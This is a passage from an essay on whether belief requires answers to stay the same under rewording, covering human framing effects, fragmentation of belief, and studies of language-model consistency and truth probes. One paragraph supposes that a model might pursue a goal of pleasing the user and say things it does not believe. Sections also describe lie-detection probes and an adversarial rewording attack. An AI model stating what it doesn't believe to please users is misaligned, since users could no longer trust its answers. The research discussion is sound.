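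However, choices in the disease problem depend on what people want as well as on what they believe. The problem states the probabilities, so both groups may have believed the same things. Part of Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2. But losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble now looks better even though no credence has changed.

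Another experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe comes closer to testing belief. Participants read about ground beef that was "85% lean" or "15% fat", and rated how lean or fatty it was compared with other beef on the market. Each person saw both descriptions, and 45% gave them different ratings. The researchers then put the descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let people change their answers. Only 15% did, so at least 30% of the participants still rated the two descriptions differently.

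### Are the two versions really equivalent?

One reply is that the sentences in the disease problem don't mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean "at least 200", and may similarly take "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". On these readings, the programme described by the first sentence is better than the one described by the second, and people are right to treat them differently.

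DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this by asking 1,697 American adults to make choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, they took the gamble 23.8% of the time when the text described gains and 47.5% when it described losses. When the descriptions of both options included the good and bad parts of each outcome, they took it 25.0% and 34.9% of the time, respectively. The gap fell from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9, so incomplete descriptions may account for more than half of the effect but probably not all of it.

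McKenzie and colleagues retell a different argument from the linguist Bart Geurts. If two sentences were synonyms, swapping one for the other inside a longer sentence shouldn't change its meaning. But someone can be glad that 200 people will survive without being glad that the other 400 won't. This is a reason to count the two descriptions as different propositions on a fine-grained view, but it doesn't show that someone who understands both should choose differently depending on which one they read. McKenzie and colleagues are also unsure why a difference in meaning should matter to a choice if it carries no useful information.

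### What a speaker's words reveal

The choice of wording sometimes carries useful information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different evidence, because speakers don't choose their words at random. The listener learns from the speaker's choice of wording as well as from what the sentence says.

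In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment on how speakers choose their wording. People rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of those whose die had one black side said how many rolls were black. Only 36% of those with five black sides did. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more than they would have expected.

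A listener can use this to infer how many sides of the die are black. Suppose you think it equally likely that the die has one black side or five, and you hear "it came up black three times out of six". The probability that it has one black side is then 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If you hear "it came up white three times out of six" instead, the probability is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. A rational listener therefore draws different conclusions from two reports of the same rolls.

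The general argument needs only Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Let C be some background fact, and let "A" and "B" be the two descriptions a speaker might use. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | speaker says "A") > P(C | speaker says "B").

If C matters to the listener's decision, the listener should respond differently to the two descriptions. Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent when the listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

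Listeners do seem to pick up on such clues. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Their answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggested they hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

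The beef ratings may have a similar explanation. If sellers tend to mention fat when there is a lot of it, "15% fat" is evidence that the beef is fattier than usual, and people who rate it as fattier are making a sound inference. This explanation works less well for people who kept two different ratings after learning that only the wording differed.

A person's belief in the original claim can stay the same even when the choice of wording leaks information. Someone can be equally sure that beef is 85% lean and that it is 15% fat, yet draw different conclusions about how it compares with other beef. A tester who used the comparison to measure the person's belief about fat content would wrongly conclude that this belief had changed. To avoid this error, the tester should either limit T, the set of meaning-preserving changes, to rewordings that are also information-equivalent, or tell people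 that a coin toss decided the wording.

It is less clear whether leakage explains the disease problem. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people read full descriptions of both programmes, chose one, and then described them to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so people's wording gave a clue to their preference. But in the original problem both options use the same framing, and nobody has shown why describing both in terms of lives saved should favour the certain option. McKenzie and colleagues still consider the question open.

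They offer another defence of people who switch. Someone may have no settled preference between saving 200 people for certain and taking a chance on saving all 600. If so, neither choice is a mistake, and the wording may determine which one they make. Belief may work similarly. A person who thinks rain is likely but has no exact credence might say 70% to one question and 65% to another. Neither number is wrong, and it would be strange to conclude that the person has no opinion about the rain.

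### A neighbour's name

Memory gives a simpler example of a belief that shows up under one question and not another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. But when asked who lives in 23-H, he says that he knows this and can't come up with the name.

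One of the two questions asks for a number and the other for a name, so they aren't paraphrases. But a full answer to either would express the same proposition, that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden. Jack would probably also say "yes" if asked whether Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, however the question was worded. He could therefore pass a test of yes-or-no questions and fail one that required him to produce the answer.

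The main theories of belief give different reasons for saying whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, but none of them requires him to answer both questions.

On a representational theory of belief, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, believing something means having a mental representation of it that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Jack presumably has a stored record that links the name to the apartment. The name brings it to mind and the number doesn't, so he has the belief but sometimes fails to retrieve it. On this view, an unstable answer is only weak evidence that a belief is missing. Tests on a model's activations could have the same problem. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model's lasting representations would lie in its weights, the numbers set during training, while its activations would contain only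 what a prompt calls up. A test that looked at activations for one unhelpful prompt could then miss something the model had stored.

On Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory, to believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H is to be disposed to act, think and feel as people would expect of someone who believes it. This doesn't require a stored record. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert can be quiet at some parties, and there is no exact number of quiet evenings after which they stop being one. Jack has many of the relevant dispositions and lacks a few, so we might say that he believes it but has trouble recalling the name.

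Other cases are more evenly mixed, and Schwitzgebel calls these in-between. In one, which Elga and Rayo retell, a woman called Juliet argues sincerely that people of all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions are consistently racist. When she helps choose a new office manager, no black applicant ever seems to her the most capable. Juliet would give the same answer however a questionnaire phrased the issue, so a test based only on her answers would not detect the conflict with the rest of her behavior.

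Schwitzgebel has also described a looser sense of belief that doesn't require consciousness. To have a belief in this sense, a language model would have to state the proposition consistently when asked about it, rely on it when it bears on another question, and rarely deny it or claim not to know. These dispositions would also have to be fairly stable unless new evidence came in. This is a weak form of the invariance criterion, with words such as "consistently" and "rarely" instead of an equation. Schwitzgebel thinks the standard should be only as strict as the purpose requires, since people are far from consistent too.

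Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett hold, roughly, that a person believes whatever we would attribute to them in the best overall interpretation of their behaviour. We have to work out beliefs and desires together, since a man who carries an umbrella might expect rain or might be returning it to a friend. If we say that Jack believes his neighbour lives in 23-H, we can explain why he delivers a letter for her to the right door, but we have to add that he is bad at recalling her name. If we say that he has no such belief, we can't explain his quick answer to the first question.

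Instability matters more on this view when it is so widespread that no interpretation works well. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence about the goal, because otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency.

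### Beliefs that depend on the task

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested that one mind can contain several bodies of belief, each guiding the person in different situations. Philosophers call this view fragmentation. In 1982, Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he used different beliefs on different occasions and never put all three together.

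Elga and Rayo turn the idea into what they call an access table. Each row lists a situation in which a person has to act or answer and the information available to them then. Jack's table has one row for when he hears Beatrice Ogden's name, where he can use the information that she lives in 23-H, and another for when he hears only the apartment number, where he can't.

They argue that something like this is unavoidable. Jack can supply the apartment number but not the name. He must believe the proposition to supply the number, so believing it can't be enough to answer both questions. If Jack instead has no belief until he hears the name, and forms one at that moment, we still need to explain how he forms it so quickly. The natural explanation is that he already had a memory that some questions bring back and others don't, which again makes what he can use depend on the situation.

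Their word puzzle illustrates the same point. Is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Most people have to think about it, even though they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years. When they hear the answer, they may well feel that they already knew it.

The table is most useful when a person has conflicting information. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a man with no beard. A second witness does the opposite.

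| Situation | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking from a line-up | The man had a beard | The man had no beard |
| Helping with a sketch | The man had no beard | The man had a beard |

To predict what either witness will do, we need to know which belief goes with which task. Saying that each witness both believes and disbelieves that the man had a beard isn't enough, because this describes both witnesses equally well and they behave differently. They aren't simply unsure either, since each is confident in both situations.

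The table can also hold credences. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo represent one state of mind as a family of credence functions, each tied to a kind of choice. We can write bₖ(p) for a person's credence in p in situation k. The first witness's credence that the man had a beard might be 0.9 at a line-up and 0.1 with the sketch artist. Averaging these to 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the witness is unsure in both situations.

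Under the strict invariance criterion, a person believes a proposition overall only if it is available in every row of the table, so the witness has no belief about the beard. A much more generous rule requires only one row, which gives her two contradictory beliefs. Stalnaker relied on such a rule for belief, and Lewis tentatively accepted one for knowledge. Faghih and colleagues' standard for knowledge in models is similarly generous. Elga and Rayo reject the generous rule and prefer one based on Schwitzgebel's view, under which a person has a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we associate with it.

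The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation a promising account of how people fail to put together facts they already know, but still "a crude simplification". His example is a chess player who knows every fact about the position but overlooks that a move allows an easy checkmate.

### A logic for framing

Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün developed a formal model of believers who are open to framing in *The Logic of Framing Effects* (2023). They distinguish beliefs that are active in working memory from those that lie inactive in long-term memory. They also give each sentence a topic, which is what the sentence is about. In outline, someone actively believes a sentence x when two conditions hold:

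1. x is true in every possible world that the person's beliefs leave open.
2. The topic of x is among the things the person currently has in mind.

Two sentences that are true in the same worlds can't differ on the first condition, but they can differ on the second. For example, a patient who is thinking only about survival may actively believe "nine in ten patients survive the operation" but not "one in ten patients dies". The patient can still believe the second sentence inactively, and will recognise it as soon as someone mentions deaths.

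This shows that a believer can fail the invariance test and still follow clear logical rules. However, the model covers only people who accept one claim and have no active view on its equivalent. It can't represent someone who accepts one and rejects the other, because no single non-empty set of open worlds can make the claim true everywhere and its equivalent false everywhere. Pierre and the two witnesses do accept one and reject the other, so modeling them requires something closer to fragments, with a different set of open worlds for each situation.

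### What a defender of the criterion can still say

The strict criterion fails as a definition because Jack and the patient have beliefs that don't show up in their answers to every equivalent question. A defender could weaken the criterion in three ways.

The simplest option is to require enough invariance instead of perfect invariance. This fits Schwitzgebel's theory and allows for ordinary lapses of memory. It also means that a score alone can't determine whether someone holds a belief. If a person gives the same answer to nine rewordings out of ten, it matters whether the tenth was a confusing double negative or the only one that resembled real life. A nurse who knows a drug's safe dose in a written exam but not at the bedside doesn't know it well enough for the job.

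Another option is to treat invariance as an ideal that real believers only approach, like logical consistency. Tversky and Kahneman saw rational choice this way, and compared a change of framing to a change of viewpoint, which shouldn't alter which of two mountains looks taller. But this ideal measures how well someone's beliefs are organised, not whether they have any. Many people also reject it when it conflicts with their own choices. In a 1993 study by Frisch, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording were asked whether they should treat both versions alike. In one experiment 69% agreed, and in another only 47% did. Some of the rest may have had good reason, because the wording can leak information, so the ideal should apply only to rewordings that give no extra information.

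The last option is to index belief to a situation and require invariance only within it:

bₖ(t(x)) = bₖ(x) for every rewording t that keeps the person in situation k.

Jack passes this version. When he hears his neighbour's name, he can say where she lives whether the question is "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" or "Which apartment is Beatrice Ogden's?" The witness passes too, with one belief for line-ups and another for sketches. But it is hard to decide what counts as a single situation. Elga and Rayo suggest dividing situations finely enough to explain as much of a person's behaviour as possible, but broadly enough that the table still describes that behaviour systematically and doesn't just list everything the person does. Without such a limit, every wording could count as its own situation, and the criterion would again rule out nothing.

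## How stable are models' answers when a question is reworded or reformatted?

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 to each of two wordings of a question. If we ask each wording once, the chance of getting one "yes" and one "no" is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A tester who counted mismatches would report 18% inconsistency, even though the rewording didn't change the model's probabilities.

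To avoid this mistake, the tester can ask each wording many times and compare how often the model says "yes". Let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" for the two wordings. Answers to different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the wording. If we subtract the average of these last two from the disagreement between wordings, we get

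[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²,

which is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the two wordings disagree 42% of the time and repeats of one wording disagree 33% of the time on average. The remaining 9% is the square of the 0.3 gap. Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. With 100 answers to each wording and probabilities near 0.9, a gap of less than about 0.08 could easily be chance.

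Many researchers instead switch off random sampling, as Faghih and colleagues did, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. Repeated runs then give the same answer, but researchers can no longer detect the drop from 0.9 to 0.6. This method is also less informative for models that reason in writing before they answer, because different chains of reasoning could lead to different answers and a single run shows only one chain.

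Accuracy can also make a model look stable. Suppose a model gets 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions right in each of two wordings. Its two answers to a question differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen on at most 5% + 5% = 10% of the questions, so its answers must agree on at least 90%. For a model that is right 60% of the time in each wording, the minimum is 20%. An agreement rate of 92% would be close to the lowest possible for the first model but high for the second.

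Consistency is more revealing on questions a model gets wrong, because accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement there. The small models that Hase and colleagues tested were much less consistent on those questions, which suggests many of the wrong answers were closer to guesses than to stable false beliefs.

### Why a sentence's probability is not a credence

It may seem simpler to skip the questions and look at how probable the model finds the sentence itself. If a sentence s consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, its probability is

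P(s) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) uses the negative logarithm of this number to compare how well models predict the same content in different languages. However, it rejects the assumption that a model should give similar probabilities to paraphrases within one language, because paraphrases often carry different information. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" asks whether you know the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might also ask whether you have a board.

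Even perfect paraphrases of a claim shouldn't all have a probability equal to the model's credence in the claim. P(s) is the chance that s is the text that comes next. Only one text can come next, so the probabilities of all possible next complete sentences add up to at most 1. But someone who is 99% sure that vipers are vertebrates should be 99% sure of every sentence that says so, and for ten such sentences these credences add up to 9.9.

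A sentence's probability also depends on its length and style. "Vipers belong to the vertebrates" may be much less probable than "Vipers are vertebrates" because people rarely write it. A popular falsehood can be more probable than an accurate but clumsy correction.

A better estimate of credence comes from asking whether the sentence is true and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies:

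b(s) = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")).

The tester now compares the probabilities of the same two words for every paraphrase, so a rare phrasing no longer lowers the score just by being rare. The estimate can still be off if the model tends to say "true" regardless of the question. Testers can check for this by also asking about the sentence's negation.

### Older models, punctuation and rigid scoring

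Early experiments found that models' answers often changed when the wording did. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. They left a blank for the answer and had models fill it in. The large version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, gave the same answer for about 61% of pairs of patterns. It got about 48% of the facts right with one standard pattern, but only about 30% right with every pattern.

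Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of questions, such as colons, spaces and capital letters in the labels. On one task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That was an extreme case, and the median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

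Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of fixed strings, such as "A" and "B", instead of looking at what the model would write. If the model would have started its reply with "The answer is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to its choice. With open questions, a program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct synonym.

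Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared rigid scoring with scoring by another AI model, which judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. On mathematics problems, scoring by a program that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable as scoring by the judge.

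However, a model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two formats. It gets only questions 1 to 10 wrong in the first format and only questions 11 to 20 wrong in the second. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but on 20 questions it was right in one format and wrong in the other.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers received the same grade. They count this as evidence that the template has little effect, which is reasonable for ranking models by accuracy. But the invariance criterion applies to individual propositions, and the grade changed at least once for 27% of the questions overall and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

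These templates changed only the instructions around a question, so the results can't show how models respond when the question itself is reworded. The results also don't account for the conflicts that Faghih and colleagues found on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues note that SimpleQA has no rigid, rule-based scorer, so rigid scoring probably didn't cause those conflicts.

The format also includes the order of the answer options. In *SO-Arena* (2026), 14 of 18 models scored above 0.8 for keeping the same answer when only the order changed. People are sensitive to order too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI models can stand in for survey respondents, reports that when researchers reversed the options for a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one of the categories fell by about 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by half a point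 or less for OpenAI and Qwen models but fell by 10.6 points for a Mistral model.

### Leading questions and negation

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, changed the questions themselves. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The correct label is "courts". Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered questions such as "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and "Is this a consumer question?" Some versions added a remark that pointed towards the right or wrong label. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

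Each case produced about 63 yes-or-no questions. The models got 52 to 61% of them right on average, and no model got every question right for even one case. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a model answers correctly depends on the surface form of the question.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every plain question has a negated partner with the opposite answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%, not much below these models' scores. A model with a 57% chance of getting each question right and independent errors would get 63 in a row right less than once in a trillion attempts. A score of zero on complete cases therefore adds little information beyond the low average.

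Answering "no" to a negated question is also ambiguous. In reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?", it could mean "no, you're wrong" or "no, it isn't". The scoring accepts only the first reading, so a model that classified the case correctly but used "no" in the second sense would lose the point. A fairer test of equivariance would ask for a full sentence or the name of the category.

The multiple-choice version comes closer to this, because the model must pick one of four categories and the right choice stays the same however the question is phrased. It includes three real paraphrases: "Is this A?", "This is A, correct?" and "This is A, right?" The table compares a model's average accuracy across these wordings with how often the model got all three right.

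| Model | Right category named: average | Right category named: all three | Wrong category named: average | Wrong category named: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 79.4% | 27.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 77.8% | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.1% |

Requiring correct answers to all three wordings lowered scores by only about 3 to 9 percentage points across all nine models. Naming a wrong category instead of the right one had a much larger effect on the smaller models. Mistral 7B's average fell by 60 points, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell by about 6.

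A question that suggests "consumer" and one that suggests "courts" hint at different answers, so they aren't paraphrases. A listener may reasonably treat the speaker's choice of words as evidence, as with the half-empty cup. Mistral 7B gave the hint far too much weight, but that is a different fault from answering paraphrases inconsistently.

Wording can also change which question a model answers. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 expressions of belief, such as "I think the answer is 3". The models had to confirm what the user believed, but they often checked whether the belief was true instead. An instruction not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. A tester who saw only the changing answers might conclude that the models had unstable beliefs about the user, when the models had been answering a different question.

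### Searching for a wording that fails

The paraphrases in *Framing QA* are short and ordinary. *Hallucination-R1* instead trained a small model to find rewordings that cause errors. It rewarded this model when an AI judge decided that a rewording kept the question's meaning and the answering model then answered incorrectly. The researchers tested the finished system on questions that other models had answered correctly in their original form.

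GPT-5, the strongest model tested, got 9.9% of these questions wrong after a single rewording on SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions. With five rewordings, it got at least one wrong for 26.0% of them. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the figures were 6.2% and 14.6%. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did far worse on TruthfulQA, at 48.0% and 87.0%.

These figures count only changes from right to wrong, including any lucky guesses that became errors, because every question started with a correct answer. In another experiment in the same paper, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters answered up to eight rewordings of each question in SimpleQuestions. Only 22% of its answers were right, but it got 42% of the questions right in at least one wording. So rewording helps this model on many questions and hurts it on others.

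The AI judge is another weak point. If a rewording subtly changes the question and the judge misses it, the model can easily give a wrong answer, so the training may favour such rewordings. If the judge missed a change of meaning in a few percent of cases, this could explain a good part of GPT-5's errors, though not the much higher error rates of small models. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's errors may affect their results. They also checked whether length or grammatical complexity could explain the errors of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found that the rewordings that caused errors were about as long and complex as the ones that didn't.

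### What the newest models get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, including the strongest public ones, on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, one question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four versions correctly on all four attempts for 85.8% of the families.

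The stricter test would produce a gap even if wording made no difference, so the gap of about 11 points is not by itself evidence that wording matters. To pass a family, a model must give 16 correct answers. If it had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The real models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few families.

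*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the four versions change the objects or the layout, not just the wording, so the correct answer may change too. It also attributes 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture and counts them correctly in another hasn't given conflicting answers about the same fact.

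The exam therefore shows that even very strong models are sometimes unreliable on simple tasks, but not how much of this is due to wording. To measure that, researchers could ask a model one question 16 times, then four strict paraphrases of it four times each. If the model passed less often with the paraphrases across many questions, and the paraphrases were no harder on average, wording would be the likely cause. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

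### Does belief require stability on average or in the worst case?

These experiments measure two different kinds of invariance. Average invariance is about how far a model's credence moves under a typical rewording. Worst-case invariance is about the rewording that moves it furthest. If D describes how often each rewording in T comes up, the two quantities are

average change = E over t drawn from D of |b(t(x)) − b(x)|,

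worst-case change = the maximum over t in T of |b(t(x)) − b(x)|.

The same data can look very different depending on which of these measures a researcher reports. In the human grading by Hua and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement across the 12 templates was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but only 73% of the questions received the same grade under every template.

Worst-case results also depend heavily on how many rewordings a tester tries. If each rewording independently has a 1% chance of causing an error, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The results also depend on who writes the rewordings. In *Hallucination-R1*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got 10.8% of the SimpleQuestions items right in every wording when it wrote the rewordings itself, but only 5.7% when a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them. Its average accuracy changed much less, from 24.5% to 21.6%.

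The strict criterion requires answers to stay the same under every t in T. People would rarely meet it. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the questions in Humanity's First Exam, so they would probably fail many families if they had to give 16 correct answers in a row. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people's answers to questions about values agreed across paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine AI systems gave answers that always agreed. It would be odd to conclude that those eight systems have values and that people often don't.

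Average invariance over the wordings people actually use is therefore a more plausible requirement for belief, and it fits Schwitzgebel's looser standard. But an average can hide consistent failure in one setting, as with the nurse who knows the safe dose in the exam but not at the bedside. Testers should report the average separately for each kind of rewording, and also for each question, since a model's answers may be stable for some facts and not for others.

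GPT-5's results suggest that its stability varies from question to question. If every question had the same 9.9% chance of failing under each rewording, and the failures were independent, about 41% of the questions would fail at least once in five rewordings. The actual figure was 26.0%, so failures were concentrated in a smaller group of questions. For the rest, five deliberate attempts to find a paraphrase that caused a failure usually found none.

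## Do internal signals of truth survive rewording?

Even when a model's answers change with the wording, its activations may contain a steadier signal of truth. Researchers look for this signal with probes.

### How a truth probe works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, half of them true and half false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activation h of its last token at one layer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, h is a list of 4,096 numbers.
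3. Find a list of weights w and a constant a such that σ(w·h + a) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Test the probe on statements that were not in the training set.

The weights w define a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. A simpler way to get one is to subtract the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones.

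A probe's score stays the same under a rewording t when

w·[h(t(x)) − h(x)] = 0,

which means that the activation moves only at right angles to w. Negation should instead reverse the sign of w·h + a.

### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network as a probe on simple statements about six topics, such as cities and animals. The probe could often tell true statements from false ones on a topic left out of its training. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that adding negated sentences lowered the accuracy of such probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

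Marks and Tegmark (2023) were more optimistic in *The Geometry of Truth*. They found truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another, and showed that editing activations along such a direction could change whether a model treated a statement as true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation of the trouble with negation in *Truth Is Universal*. On their account, truth shows up along two directions. One, g, works in the same way for all statements, and the other, q, reverses for negated ones. Roughly,

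h ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | Position along g | Position along q |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | +1 | +1 |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | +1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | +1 |

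In plain statements the two positions always match, so training a probe only on these doesn't favor g over q, and the probe may add the two. It then gives +2 to true statements and −2 to false ones. For negated statements the sum is 0 whether they are true or false, so the probe can't tell them apart. If it gives q more weight than g, it ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on both kinds of statement fixes this, because only g then predicts truth. A probe can therefore fail on negated statements even when the model contains a stable signal of truth.

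### Typos, odd word order and translation

The most extensive evidence that internal signals are fragile comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets were Azaria and Mitchell's statements, TruthfulQA, and two collections of exam-style questions, MMLU and OpenBookQA. For the last three, they joined each question to a right or wrong answer.

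They measured the model's signals of truth in three ways. Two were probes, one linear like the one described above and the other a small neural network. The third method, P(True), shows the model six examples and then compares the probabilities it assigns to its two possible verdicts on a statement.

Haller and colleagues then added one to five typos to the text, or inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters. They also negated statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."

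To measure how unfamiliar each version was to a model, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Perplexity is only a stand-in for how well the training data cover a text, but the two can be compared for an OLMo model, whose training data are public. Versions with higher perplexity contained fewer word sequences that were common in those data, with a correlation of −0.69.

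For each model and dataset, they fitted a line to show how AUROC changed as average perplexity rose. A slope of zero means that AUROC stayed the same as the text became less familiar, and a steep negative slope means that it fell quickly. The table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe in four of the ten models, with standard errors.

| Model | True/false statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
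|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | +0.29 ± 0.29 |

On the simple true/false statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell with rewording, both for the linear probe (slope −0.46) and for P(True), which uses the model's own verdicts (−0.64). For the neural-network probe, the decline was steeper on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly (−0.67) than on all the questions (−0.53).

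Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations". That fits the Llama and OLMo models better than the two Gemma models, where six of the eight slopes for the neural-network probe were no more than one standard error from zero. But a flat slope can reflect a low starting AUROC rather than robustness. The smallest Llama model started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall, so Haller and colleagues left it out when they compared models of different sizes.

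The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but some are below −1. That is impossible for a slope standardised in the usual way with a single predictor, because it is a correlation. The slopes must therefore depend on the scale of perplexity. If garbled text raises perplexity less in a large model than in a small one, the same loss of AUROC gives a steeper slope. This might partly explain why the 70-billion-parameter model looks the most fragile.

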